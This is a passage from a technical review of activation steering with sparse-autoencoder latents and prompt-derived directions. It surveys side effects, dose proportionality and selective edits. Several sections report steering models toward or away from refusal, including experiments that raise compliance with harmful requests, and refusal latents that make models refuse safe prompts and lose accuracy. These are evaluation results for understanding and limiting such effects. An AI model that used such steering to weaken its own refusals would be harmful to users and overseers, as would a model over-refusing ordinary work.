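| Qwen3 8B, layer 18 | 32,768 | 13% | about 0 | 0.275 |

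At layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B, the steered text broke down and the correlation was not significant. Khan and colleagues attribute this to longer activation vectors at that layer, which made the same settings about 2.5 times as forceful as at layer 22. At layer 36 of the 9B model, nearly half the latents never reached the threshold. They conclude that the relationship weakens toward the end of a model, although in the 2B model it was stronger at layer 22 than at layer 20.

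Crowding seems to predict the dose among latents that work, but the last two columns suggest that it does not reliably predict which latents will work. If isolation makes a latent hard to steer, the latents that never reached the threshold, which are the hardest to steer, should be the most isolated, and including them should not weaken the correlation much. But at layer 22 of the 2B model, including them weakened it from −0.512 to −0.222, so many of them must have been crowded. In Qwen3 8B, the latents that failed were more crowded than the rest.

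The measurements of the required dose are also rough. In the first row of the table, 87 of the 88 latents that reached the threshold did so at a dose of 2, 3 or 5. The classifier detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". It was almost always right when it reported a refusal, but in a test on 160 answers it found only 57.5% of the refusals.

Khan and colleagues argue that these misses make the relationship look weaker than it is. This is true if the misses are unrelated to crowding. But crowded latents might produce more standard refusal phrases and isolated latents more indirect refusals, and then the classifier would exaggerate the relationship.

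Co-activation again predicted little. In the condition where it appeared to matter, 59 of the 75 latents never fired on the 99 prompts used to measure co-activation. This is hard to explain, because the latents were selected for firing on such prompts. The result is therefore weak evidence about co-activation in general.

### Less force but more spread

Khan and colleagues attribute the lower dose to neighbors that also promote refusal. In support, they found that the neighbors of easy latents were about 3.4 times as aligned with refusal as those of hard ones.

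This explanation cannot be literally correct. Steering adds one vector to the activation, and deleting every neighbor from the dictionary would not change that vector, so the neighbors can only indicate something about it. The simplest possibility is that easy latents and their neighbors both point more toward refusal. Comparing latents with the same refusal alignment but different crowding would distinguish between the two explanations.

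Khan and colleagues suggest that crowded latents may be riskier, but they did not measure off-target effects. Duan's GPT-2 results are consistent with this when every latent gets the same dose. When doses are set to produce the same intended effect, the lower dose for crowded latents may cancel their extra spread. In the 16,384-latent dictionary at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, a latent one standard deviation more crowded than average has a mean cosine of 0.247 with its 50 nearest neighbors, compared with 0.141 for a latent one standard deviation less crowded than average. The table shows the typical shift in a neighbor's score, calculated here on the assumption that readouts follow the decoder directions.

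| Latent | Dose | Typical shift in a neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded | 2 | 0.49 |
| Crowded | 3 | 0.74 |
| Isolated | 3 | 0.42 |
| Isolated | 5 | 0.71 |

A crowded latent at a dose of 2 disturbs its neighbors less than an isolated one at a dose of 5, but more than an isolated one at a dose of 3. Since most latents in this condition needed a dose of 2, 3 or 5, the measurements are too coarse to show which kind disturbs its neighbors less in practice. The evidence on spread and the evidence on required dose also come mostly from different models. Crowding predicted spread best in GPT-2-small, where nobody measured the required dose. It predicted the required dose best in Gemma 2, but predicted spread only weakly there.

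The crowding prediction therefore has partial support. At a fixed dose, crowded latents caused more side effects in GPT-2-small, and perhaps slightly more in Gemma, but not in Pythia. The prediction is untested at a fixed intended effect.

Neither study shows what kind of neighbors are involved. They could be unrelated latents that overlap by chance, pieces of a split feature, or latents that have absorbed part of a more general one. The following analysis would help tell them apart.

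1. Choose properties that researchers can label, such as first letters or word categories, and train a probe for each. Decoder cosine alone would miss cases like the "short" latent.
2. Sort each steered latent's neighbors into groups. Split siblings resemble the same latent in a narrower dictionary and rarely fire together. An absorbing latent writes a probe's direction on tokens where the main latent is silent. Chance neighbors have no such relationship, and their overlap should not recur in a separately trained model.
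3. Calculate crowding separately for each group, as the sum of the squared overlaps $e_i \cdot d_j$. Use the three numbers to predict changes in the probes and in the model's answers, both at a fixed dose and at a fixed intended effect.
4. Remove from the steering direction the part it shares with one group, restore its length and steer again. As a control, remove an equally large part at random.

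If the side effects come from overlap with chance neighbors, removing the shared part should reduce them and leave the intended effect almost unchanged. If the neighbors are split siblings, the shared part is probably the broad feature itself, so removing it should also weaken the intended effect.

Another check is to compare two dictionaries of different widths. Some latents have nearly the same decoder direction in both but more neighbors in the wider one. Steering with either version makes almost the same edit, so the difference in the number of neighbors cannot help predict what the edit does.

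### Descriptions, correlations and gradients

People usually choose latents for steering by their descriptions or by how well their activity correlates with a behavior. Descriptions are a weak guide. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared how easily a language model could describe their latents with how well the latents steered. In about 65% of pairs, the SAE whose latents were easier to describe also steered better, where chance would give 50% (calculated here from the published rank correlation of 0.298). The relationship disappeared among latents chosen for their large effect on the model's confidence.

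Correlations have a more basic limitation, which an October 2026 paper, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, states as a theorem. Ordinary inputs show how a model responds only to the activations that actually occur. Suppose that we observe two activations, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and that $v$ is a direction perpendicular to $x_1 - x_2$. Replace the model's output function $F(x)$ with

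$$F_t(x) = F(x) + t\, v \cdot (x - x_1).$$

For any number $t$, the new function gives the same outputs on both inputs, so every correlation stays the same. But the effect of a small push along $v$ changes by $t$ per unit of dose, so the observations are compatible with any effect of steering along $v$, positive or negative. The theorem assumes nothing else is known about $F$. The gradients of an actual model remove the ambiguity for small edits.

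The experiments covered four models and tasks such as naming a country's capital. For 380 combinations of a latent and a task, researchers predicted the effect of a small push in two ways, from the model's gradient and from a regression of the output on the latent's score. The gradient had the correct sign in all 380 cases. The regression slope had the opposite sign in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the model, and was typically 130 to 400 times the actual effect.

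Gradients also predicted the sign of 91% to 97% of ablation effects, compared with 17% to 35% for the regression. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the regression used only the last token and so predicted no effect for latents that fired earlier in the prompt.

These results suggest that gradients forecast side effects better than crowding does, but they don't always take less compute than steering. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient of one output, which predicts every latent's effect on that output, so it is an efficient way to find the latents that affect a chosen behavior. Forecasting one latent's side effects on hundreds of outputs would take hundreds of backward passes, while a single steered run measures them all at once, at least for the next token (an observation made here). Using the SAE's weights takes less compute than either, because it requires no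 model run.

### How far proportionality holds

The gradient experiments also test the prediction that effects are proportional to the dose until something crosses a threshold. When the dose was a quarter of the standard deviation of the latent's score, the typical ratio of actual to predicted effect was between 1.000 and 1.001. When the dose equaled the latent's maximum activation, the forecast was wrong by more than half its size in 4% to 24% of cases, depending on the model and how the researchers chose the latents. At five times that dose, it was wrong by that much in 39% to 74% of cases.

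A proportional range therefore exists, and for most of these latents it extends to about their natural maximum. Wang and colleagues set doses as multiples of a scale such as a latent's maximum activation, so steering can easily exceed this range.

Duan tested three doses in GPT-2-small. The clean group's stability was 0.603 at a dose of 0.5 and 0.604 at a dose of 2, so the direction of the effect was equally consistent across a fourfold range. But the group's collateral spread, counted per unit of logit change, rose from 0.76 at a dose of 0.5 to 1.71 at a dose of 1. If the logit change doubled with the dose, the raw count rose about 4.5-fold (calculated here). As in the random dictionary, many small shifts probably grew past the cutoff. The main test gave 3.49 at the same dose, about twice the 1.71 found here, so the two tests apparently used different counting methods, and only comparisons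 within each test are safe.

The clean group had significantly less collateral spread at doses of 0.5 and 1, but not at 2, possibly because the larger dose pushes most responsive latents past the cutoff in both groups and hides the difference between them. At such doses, the size of each latent's shift would be a better measure than the number of latents that pass the cutoff.

The dose prediction has better support than the crowding prediction, but part of it remains untested. The gradient experiments do not show whether reversing the sign of the dose reverses the effect, because their two-sided difference cancels any part of the effect that is the same in both directions. They also measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which the chosen latents were supposed to influence. Effects on unrelated outputs could stop being proportional to the dose at smaller doses.

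## Side effects measured on whole behaviors

Duan counted latents that moved, and Khan and colleagues measured a single behavior. Someone who steers a model toward shorter answers also needs to know whether the answers become less cautious, less friendly or less accurate. In August 2026, Ong and colleagues steered three models toward dozens of behaviors, one at a time, and graded the answers on all the other behaviors.

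### A matrix of 67 behaviors

The behaviors include empathy, humor, thoroughness, refusal strictness and the habit of adding tests to code. Each steering direction is the average difference between prompts that express the behavior and prompts that suppress it, taken over about 50 pairs. The researchers added it at every token in a middle layer. The 96 test prompts come from six settings, including coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests, because a behavior can only change where it has a chance to appear.

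The doses, negative and positive, are fractions of the typical activation length at the edited layer. They stay within the range where the text is still normal, meaning that it is not very repetitive and its perplexity (how improbable the text is under the unsteered model) rises by at most 20%. The limits were 0.8% to 6% of the activation length in Gemma 3 4B, but 30% to 80% in Qwen2.5 7B.

The researchers generated four answers per prompt at each of five doses, and a judge model scored them from 1 to 4. For steered behavior $i$ and measured behavior $j$, they fitted a line through the scores for each prompt and averaged the slopes to get $M_{ij}$. The size of the side effect is

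$$\Delta_{ij} = w_i\, M_{ij},$$

where $w_i$ is the width of the dose range. It is therefore the change in score from the most negative dose to the most positive one.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviors that steering reliably changed | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Tested pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median size of a significant side effect | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
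| Variance explained by cosine | 6% | 1% | 19% |
| Variance explained by the best variant of cosine | 22% | 23% | 19% |

The strongest effects were much larger than the median. Steering Gemma 3 4B toward clear explanations of policy raised its score for initiative by 1.09 points. Steering it toward initiative changed 36 other behaviors, while steering it toward detecting harmful intent changed only nine.

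A second judge from another model family ranked answers almost the same way, with a correlation of 0.93. Agreement with people is less certain. One researcher rated answers for 15 behaviors without seeing the judge's scores, and the correlation reached the preset target of 0.70 for only four.

Most of the significant side effects varied roughly linearly with dose. Tests rejected linearity for 12% to 23% of prompts, compared with the 5% expected by chance, and adding a curved term typically explained only 6% to 8% more of the variance. Because the doses run from negative to positive, the linear fit also supports the prediction that reversing the dose reverses the effect. This support is limited because an effect needed a clear slope to count as significant.

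### Elaborate and terse answers

One pattern explains about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Steering that makes a model show more initiative also tends to make it give more examples and build up explanations step by step, and makes its answers less punchy and minimal. Other steering directions do the reverse. Each matrix has fewer than five contributing patterns by a standard measure, compared with 23 to 26 after random shuffling. Many unrelated chance overlaps would not produce so few patterns.

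Steering itself seems to move many behaviors together, and this pattern doesn't seem to come from the judge rewarding long answers or confusing similar behaviors. The pattern still explained 71% to 76% of the variance after Ong and colleagues removed the effect of answer length from the scores. In answers from the unsteered models, the strongest pattern explained only about 9% to 10%.

A likely reason, inferred here, is that the prompts for thoroughness, initiative and giving examples all differ from their opposites partly in how much the model should write, so their steering directions would share a meaningful component. This would explain only part of the result, since 43% to 50% of the significant side effects lie mostly outside the main pattern.

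### Opposite effects in the two directions

Steering Gemma 3 4B toward thoroughness makes it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors that significantly affect each other, 18% to 26% have effects with opposite signs like this. When Ong and colleagues repeatedly split the prompts into random halves, these pairs kept both signs in both halves at least 95% of the time.

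When steering A and steering B affect each other with opposite signs, any symmetric measure, such as cosine, must get one of the signs wrong. Opposite signs can occur even when everything is linear, if the readout directions differ from the written ones. Take the written directions $d_A = (1, 0)$ and $d_B = (0.8, 0.6)$ from the earlier example, with the readouts $e_A = (1, 0)$ and $e_B = (-\tfrac12, \tfrac73)$. Each readout returns 1 for its own written direction. Steering B by 1 raises A by 0.8, but steering A by 1 lowers B by 0.5 (calculated here).

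The prediction that the two effects can differ therefore holds for whole behaviors. Differences in dose cannot explain this result, because a narrower dose range changes the size of an effect but not its sign. It refutes the idea that the cosine between two steering directions determines their side effects on each other, but not the more general account based on cross-coherence.

However, asymmetry is not the main reason cosine predicts so little. The matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, which averages the two effects in each pair, and an antisymmetric part, which contains half their difference and holds 35% to 41% of the total squared size. A perfect symmetric predictor could therefore capture up to 59% to 65% (calculated here), or somewhat less if each behavior's effect on itself is left out, whereas cosine explains at most 19%.

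The best variant on the Gemma models first rescales the activation space so that directions with large natural variation count for less. It explains 22% and 23% of the variance, but only 0.5% and 3% after one removes a component that all the steering directions share. A low cosine with the refusal direction also does not ensure that an edit will leave refusals alone. Directions more similar to the refusal direction did not raise refusal more. The correlations were between −0.22 and −0.11, and the confidence intervals exclude anything above 0.19.

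Geometry better predicts a direction's total side effects. The rank correlations between an aggregate of raw cosines and this total were 0.51, 0.84 and 0.34 in the three models. This resembles the crowding result for latents in GPT-2-small. The correlations are hard to interpret, though, because the researchers used smaller doses for the more disruptive directions.

### Steering along random directions

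If chance overlap caused most of these side effects, random directions should cause them too. In a control experiment by Ong and colleagues, random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, while the median significant side effect was about 30 times as large. The contrast would be stronger at matched doses, because the random directions had 7.5 times the calibrated dose. If the effect is proportional to the dose, random directions would change the scores by about 0.001 points at the calibrated dose (calculated here).

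The control used only six experimental cells and one random seed, and individual effects could be larger than 0.007 if that figure averages increases and decreases. But the geometry is another reason to expect small effects. Activations in Gemma 3 4B have 2,560 numbers, so a random direction typically has a cosine of 0.02 with the direction that changes a given behavior most. Suppose that effects are proportional to this cosine and that steering along the best direction changes the score by 3 points, the full length of the scale. A random direction would then typically change the score by 0.06 (calculated here), which is below the smallest effect that the main experiment could reliably detect (0.10 to 0.12).

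Random directions may still understate the chance overlap between real steering directions. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and differences between average activations probably lie mostly along the high-variance ones. If steering directions were effectively confined to 100 dimensions, two unrelated ones would typically have a cosine of 0.1. A better control (suggested here) would randomly swap the two prompts within each pair before averaging, to produce meaningless directions from the same part of the space.

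Other experiments with random directions gave different results, possibly because of the size of the edit. *Angular Steering* (2025) describes rotating activations within a plane to change how often a model refuses. Rotating them within a plane spanned by two random directions had little or no effect in five of six models.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports that one random direction lowered the rate of a category of story events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two high steering strengths. At the lower of those strengths, the direction chosen to change that rate moved it by about 17 points one way and 24 the other (calculated from the published differences). In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), where the steering strength depends on the input, random directions lowered average accuracy over 11 tasks by 8 to 33 points.

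Chance effects therefore appear to be small, as predicted, at doses that leave the text normal, although the control was small. Chance overlap at these doses is too weak to explain most of the measured side effects. At higher doses, even a meaningless direction can do substantial damage.

### Forecasting from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues also tried to predict the matrix without steering. Their forecast needs 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers per model and has three steps.

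1. For each behavior $j$, train a linear probe $r_j$ that predicts the judge's score from the activation four or five layers after the edited one.
2. Fit a matrix $W$ that predicts the activation at this later layer from the activation at the edited layer.
3. Pass the steering direction $v_i$ through $W$ and compare the result with the probe:

$$\hat M_{ij} = r_j \cdot (W v_i) = (W^\top r_j) \cdot v_i .$$

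The second form is structured like a cross-coherence term, with $v_i$ as the written direction and $W^\top r_j$ as the readout. Swapping the two behaviors changes both vectors, so the predicted effect of editing behavior $i$ on behavior $j$ can differ in sign from the predicted effect of editing $j$ on $i$.

To test it, the researchers left out one behavior at a time and predicted its side effects. They included only measured behaviors that the probes could recognize reliably. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects, first for a new steered behavior and then for a new measured one.

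| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.145 / 0.197 | 0.135 / 0.143 | 0.282 / 0.229 |
| Cosine after rescaling | 0.244 / 0.275 | 0.274 / 0.320 | 0.248 / 0.208 |
| Probe without $W$ | 0.288 / 0.223 | 0.338 / 0.290 | 0.248 / 0.240 |
| Propagation forecast | 0.354 / 0.269 | 0.393 / 0.341 | 0.352 / 0.365 |
| Probe applied to the real shift | 0.327 / 0.271 | 0.447 / 0.365 | 0.343 / 0.349 |
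| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.827 / 0.794 | 0.890 / 0.865 | 0.907 / 0.888 |

Propagation had a higher correlation than plain cosine in all six comparisons, and the difference was significant in five. Its correlation was still far below the limit set by noise.

Most of the error comes from the probes. Giving them the real change in activation, measured by running the edit, hardly helped (fifth row). But when Ong and colleagues fitted new readouts to the measured side effects of steering the other behaviors, the correlation for a behavior left out of the fit rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. The change in activation evidently contains much more information about side effects than a probe trained on ordinary text can extract. The direction that best detects a behavior is not necessarily the one that best predicts how an edit changes it. SAE encoders also learn from ordinary activations,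 so overlaps between encoder and decoder directions may have the same weakness (an inference).

The propagation forecast gave the correct sign for 68%, 78% and 71% of the tenth of effects it ranked largest. Always guessing the more common sign would be right 50% to 58% of the time. Plain cosine reached 66%, 75% and 67% on its own top tenth, and a matched comparison found no significant difference in sign accuracy. Propagation has been shown to outperform cosine only at ranking side effects.

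The forecast also predicts poorly which effects will be large. The tenth of effects it ranked highest included only 18% to 23% of the actual largest tenth, compared with 10% expected by chance. Which behavior was measured explained 34% to 49% of the variation in effect size, while which behavior was steered explained only 5% to 15%. Checking which behaviors usually change is therefore a more reliable way to find the large effects, if someone has already measured this for other edits.

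### From average differences to latents

A difference between average activations usually contains many latents. By the SAE's own equation,

$$\bar x^{+} - \bar x^{-} = \sum_i \big(\bar z_i^{+} - \bar z_i^{-}\big)\, d_i + \big(\bar\varepsilon^{+} - \bar\varepsilon^{-}\big),$$

where the bars are averages over prompts that express (+) or suppress (−) the behavior. For small edits, the side effects of the whole direction are the same weighted sum of the effects of its latents and error (derived here). A direction for thoroughness may include latents for lists, examples and length, which an edit to one latent would leave out.

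The findings that a third to a half of pairs interact and that elaboration dominates therefore do not transfer to single latents. A latent could have fewer side effects because it is narrower, or different ones because it has absorbed other content. The point about asymmetry and the small expected effect of chance overlap do transfer, because the formula for an edit's effect does not depend on where the direction came from.

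*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that latents close to a probe's direction tend to steer comparably well. Shi and colleagues review a benchmark with a scale from 0 to 2 that combines the presence of the concept, fluency and following instructions. Instructions in the prompt scored 0.894, average differences 0.239 and SAE latents 0.165. Stronger steering made models worse at following instructions with every steering method in the benchmark, not only with latents.

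A matrix like the one for the 67 behaviors would be more informative, but studies of latents usually don't produce one. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026), for example, describes tuning latents for one personality trait at a time and leaves measuring the other traits to future work. Shi and colleagues cite explicit tests of whether other concepts are preserved only for models that are not language models, such as a model of clinical recordings. They also describe an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which adding harmful intent to two-choice questions lowered accuracy from 100% to 48.1%, and steering one refusal latent negatively raised it back to 93%. That experiment included no broad check for side effects.

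### A refusal latent and arithmetic

The best-known example of side effects from a single latent comes from *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024). The researchers looked for latents that would make Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests more often. They recorded which latents fired while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, then tested each candidate by clamping it to a high value. The most effective was latent 22373 in an SAE with 24,576 latents at the sixth layer. They kept the SAE's reconstruction error in place, so the side effects cannot be due to removing it.

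| | Unsteered | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Accuracy on exam questions (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy on questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| Accuracy on arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

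Extra refusals on safe prompts are an understandable side effect, unlike the drop in arithmetic accuracy. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so the model was trying to answer the questions and getting more of them wrong. On the multiple-choice exam questions, it became much more likely to pick option C. A similar experiment on Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 60.7% on the arithmetic problems and from 68.0% to 59.1% on the exam questions.

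The drop in accuracy may have little to do with what the latent represents. O'Brien and colleagues also clamped a latent that steers Phi-3 Mini toward Western philosophy, and this could reduce accuracy more than clamping the refusal latent did. One answer from the steered model named the computer scientist Alan Turing as the creator of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

The damage was also far from proportional to the edit. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 enlarges the edit by a fifth on tokens where the latent would otherwise be inactive, but the loss on exam questions more than tripled, from 10 to 33 points, and the loss on arithmetic nearly quadrupled, from 13 to 47 points (calculated here). The model was well outside the proportional range at these doses, so the result does not contradict the prediction that chance overlap has little effect at moderate doses.

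It also does not show that refusal depends on arithmetic ability. A useful control would push Phi-3 Mini equally far along random directions and randomly chosen latents. If those edits did as much damage, the size of the push would explain it. If they did much less, the next step would be to look for something the refusal and philosophy latents share with reasoning.

### Later work on preserved abilities

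Steering several latents at once can have side effects just as severe. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that chooses latents and their values from a description of the desired behavior. They used it for 14 behaviors while two Llama models answered 171 exam questions.

Accuracy fell from 64% to 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 86% to 73% in the 70-billion-parameter model. Prompting for the same behavior did not lower accuracy, but it changed behavior less. In the smaller model, the behavior score was 2.98 with prompting, 3.34 with Auto Steer, and 2.78 with no intervention.

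The loss of accuracy varied widely between behaviors. In the smaller model, steering toward concise answers left accuracy at 61%, but steering toward humor reduced it to 32% and steering toward educational answers to 25%. Because prompting for the same styles did not cause similar losses, Sprejer and colleagues attribute them to the intervention rather than the styles. Part of the loss comes from responses without the required answer tag, which they counted as wrong.

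Such damage can also be mistaken for success. In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested earlier SAE steering methods on harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks. Some methods barely changed the answers. Others produced fewer harmful answers because the text became incoherent, not because the model refused.

Smaller edits do less harm. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) sets each latent's steering strength to its average activation on correctly answered examples. Steering one latent per layer raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on exam questions from 52.2% to 55.5%, a gain similar to fine-tuning's. Of the answers steering changed, 21% got worse, compared with 41% for fine-tuning. If these percentages count only answers that switched between right and wrong, steering turned about 1% of all answers from right to wrong, and fine-tuning about 8% (calculated here).

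The benefit was not consistent across tasks. On arithmetic problems, the same method lowered average accuracy from 54% to 40%, with large differences between runs. A version that steered only one latent was safer but had little effect. The average score moved by less than one point on seven of eight benchmarks, even though Cho and colleagues chose the latent separately for each one.

Side effects also depend on which tokens the edit steers. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) compares steering only the last token of the prompt with steering every token. On exam questions, the paper's method and the best earlier one performed similarly when they steered only the last token. When they steered every token, the earlier method reduced the model's output to fragments of web addresses, while the new one preserved most of the model's ability.

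Cho and colleagues also applied the latents chosen for one task to other tasks, producing a very small matrix of cross-effects for SAE edits. Latents chosen for exam questions lowered accuracy on a test of social bias by 0.8 points, while latents chosen for the bias test raised accuracy on exam questions by 2.5 points. By this report's count, two of the six pairs of tasks show this pattern, in which accuracy rises in one direction and falls in the other. The published matrix gives no error margins, and a difference of 0.8 points could be noise. The edits also combine latents from many layers, so this is only weak evidence that the side effects of a single latent are asymmetric.

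## Edits designed to leave other features alone

Steering usually adds an unmodified direction from an SAE or a set of prompts. If we know which other features matter, we can instead choose a vector that raises the target feature and avoids affecting them. We can use linear algebra to find the best such vector and the tradeoff it involves, and several methods published since 2024 follow the same idea. Derivations below without a citation are original.

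### The shortest selective edit

Let $v_t$ be the readout direction of the target feature, and let $v_1, \dots, v_m$ be the readouts to protect. We want the shortest vector $s$ that raises the target by one unit and leaves the protected readouts unchanged:

$$v_t \cdot s = 1, \qquad v_i \cdot s = 0 \quad (i = 1, \dots, m).$$

The second condition confines $s$ to the subspace perpendicular to all the protected readouts. Let $P$ be the projection onto that subspace. Then $v_t \cdot s = (P v_t) \cdot s$, which is at most $\|P v_t\|\,\|s\|$, so $s$ must have a length of at least $1/\|P v_t\|$. The vector that reaches this minimum points along $P v_t$:

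$$s = \frac{P v_t}{\|P v_t\|^2}.$$

If $v_t$ has length 1, the shortest edit without protection is $v_t$. Protection therefore multiplies the required length by $1/\|P v_t\|$, which equals $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$ for a single protected readout at cosine $c$. The table applies this formula to cosines from earlier sections, assuming that the readouts overlap as much as the directions measured there.

| Cosine | Example | Required length |
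|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | The "short" latent and the S probe | 1.01 |
| 0.39 | A refusal latent and its closest neighbor, on average | 1.09 |
| 0.707 | A fully absorbed parent and child | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | Two split siblings | 1.67 |
| 0.95 | Near-duplicates | 3.2 |

Leaving a near-duplicate of the target feature undisturbed triples the size of the edit, whereas leaving one ordinary neighbor undisturbed barely increases it. The larger edit disturbs every unprotected feature more and is more likely to leave the range in which effects are proportional to the edit's size.

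An edit can protect at most $n-1$ linearly independent readouts, because $n$ of them span the whole space and only $s = 0$ leaves them all unchanged. Even within this limit, the edit exists only if $v_t$ is not a linear combination of the protected readouts. In Gemma 2 2B the limit is 2,303, or 14% of the other latents in a dictionary of 16,384.

The cost rises well before that limit. If the readouts are random unit vectors, $m$ protected ones account for about $m/n$ of the target's squared length. The squared length of the edit then grows by a factor of $n/(n-m)$, and the squared shifts of the unprotected latents add up to about

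$$\frac{N - 1 - m}{n - m}.$$

With $n = 2304$ and $N = 16{,}384$, this total is 7.1 without protection, 7.4 with 100 protected latents, 13 with 1,152 and 47 with 2,000. Protecting some latents moves the disturbance to others and increases the total.

### Weighted protection

Strict protection treats a tiny change in a protected feature as unacceptable and ignores every other feature. A softer rule gives each readout a weight $q_i$ and minimizes the weighted sum of squared shifts:

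$$\sum_i q_i\,(v_i \cdot s)^2 = s^\top Q\, s, \qquad Q = \sum_i q_i\, v_i v_i^\top, \qquad \text{subject to } v_t \cdot s = 1.$$

At the minimum, the gradient of the penalty must be parallel to $v_t$. If $Q$ is invertible, it follows that

$$s = \frac{Q^{-1} v_t}{v_t^\top Q^{-1} v_t}.$$

Strict protection is the limit in which the weights of the protected readouts become infinitely large.

When all the weights are equal, the smallest possible total disturbance to the other latents is $1/h_t - 1$, where $h_t = v_t^\top (V V^\top)^{-1} v_t$ and the columns of $V$ are all the readouts. This is the leverage limit of Borobia and colleagues with readouts and written directions swapped. As before, the average over all latents is therefore at least $N/n - 1$, or 6.1 here, even if each latent is edited with its best vector. Beyond this limit, better edits can only shift the disturbance to features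 that matter less.

If nobody knows which readouts matter, one option is to replace $Q$ with $C = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top]$, measured from the model's activations. This matrix equals the covariance when the mean activation is zero. The solution has the same form, $s \propto C^{-1} v_t$, and avoids directions in which activations are usually large.

In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use this matrix for edits that keep the length of the activation fixed. They choose how closely the edited activation $x'$ should align with the target direction, then use gradient descent to search for the activation that meets this requirement and minimizes $(x' - x)^\top C\,(x' - x)$. Without the weighting by $C$, the best solution just rotates the activation toward the target. They considered building $C$ from SAE directions instead, but a simple sum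 over latents would not account for features firing together.

In tests, the method steered four models to comply with harmful requests while accuracy was measured on six small benchmarks. At the same rate of compliance, accuracy was up to 20% higher than with ordinary additive steering. But the weighting contributed little. Compared with plain rotation, it changed the average compliance rate by between −0.7 and +2.1 points and average accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Most of the advantage over addition therefore seems to come from keeping the activation's length unchanged.

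In Qwen2.5 14B, the penalty's correlation with accuracy was below −0.9 on every benchmark. This is weaker evidence for the weighting than it seems, because the comparison includes many steering strengths, and stronger edits both increase the penalty and lower accuracy. The length of the edit alone might correlate just as well.

It is also unclear whether high-variance directions deserve more protection. In the Gemma models that Ong and colleagues studied, the best predictor of side effects was a rescaled cosine that gives those directions less weight, which suggests that edits should protect them less.

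### Learning readouts from steered text

The formulas require readouts that predict an edit's effects, which SAE encoder directions may not do. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) describes a latent in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B that fires on the name of a month when it follows a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with the latent's decoder direction makes the model write the digits of years, because a year usually comes next.

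They therefore learned the readouts from steering itself. They steered with 50,000 decoder directions from a dictionary of about 65,000 latents, and measured how the average activations of 16,384 other latents changed in the generated text. A linear map, $\hat y = xM + b$, then predicts these changes for any steering vector $x$. To target latent $j$, they use

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\|M_j\|} - \frac{Mb}{\|Mb\|},$$

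rescaled to length 1. Column $M_j$ is a learned readout for latent $j$, so the first term is the direction of the shortest unprotected edit. The second term counteracts $b$, the part of the predicted effect that is the same for every steering vector. The method thus corrects for one common side effect and does not protect a list of features.

Chalnev and colleagues scored steering on nine topics by multiplying a topic score by a coherence score. At the best dose, the targeted vectors averaged 0.360, compared with 0.217 for differences between average activations and 0.129 for single decoder directions. The targeted vectors did best on seven topics, including London, where they scored 0.538 and neither alternative exceeded 0.05. The coherence score would reflect damaged text but not a change in an unrelated behavior, so the results are stronger evidence of better steering than of selectivity.

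### Specifying protection by example

Readouts are unnecessary if one has prompts on which the model should behave as before. Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, start from an ordinary steering vector $v$ and two sets of prompts. Set $A$ contains prompts where the steering is useful, and set $B$ contains prompts where it causes harm. Let $z_s(x)$ be the activation at a later layer when $s$ steers the model. They minimize

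$$\|z_s(x_A) - z_v(x_A)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z_s(x_B) - z_0(x_B)\|^2$$

while keeping $s$ as long as $v$. The first term preserves the effect of the original vector, and the second keeps the protected prompts close to the unsteered model.

In one test, steering Qwen2.5 7B toward corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown, with the ordinary vector raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 28.7% to 45.0%. Projecting the refusal direction out of the vector did not fully restore safety, and in Llama 3.1 8B it weakened the intended effect. The optimized vector kept the intended effect and reduced harmful compliance below its unsteered level. The method needed only 32 benign and 32 harmful prompts.

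They also tried to make a refusal vector more selective. The table shows how often each model fully answered benign requests that resemble harmful ones, and how often it answered harmful requests.

| | Qwen2.5 7B: benign | Qwen2.5 7B: harmful | Llama 3.1 8B: benign | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 56.3% | 32.5% | 43.7% | 25.3% |
| Refusal vector | 38.4% | 14.1% | 39.0% | 15.3% |
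| Optimized vector | 61.3% | 27.5% | 41.0% | 20.3% |

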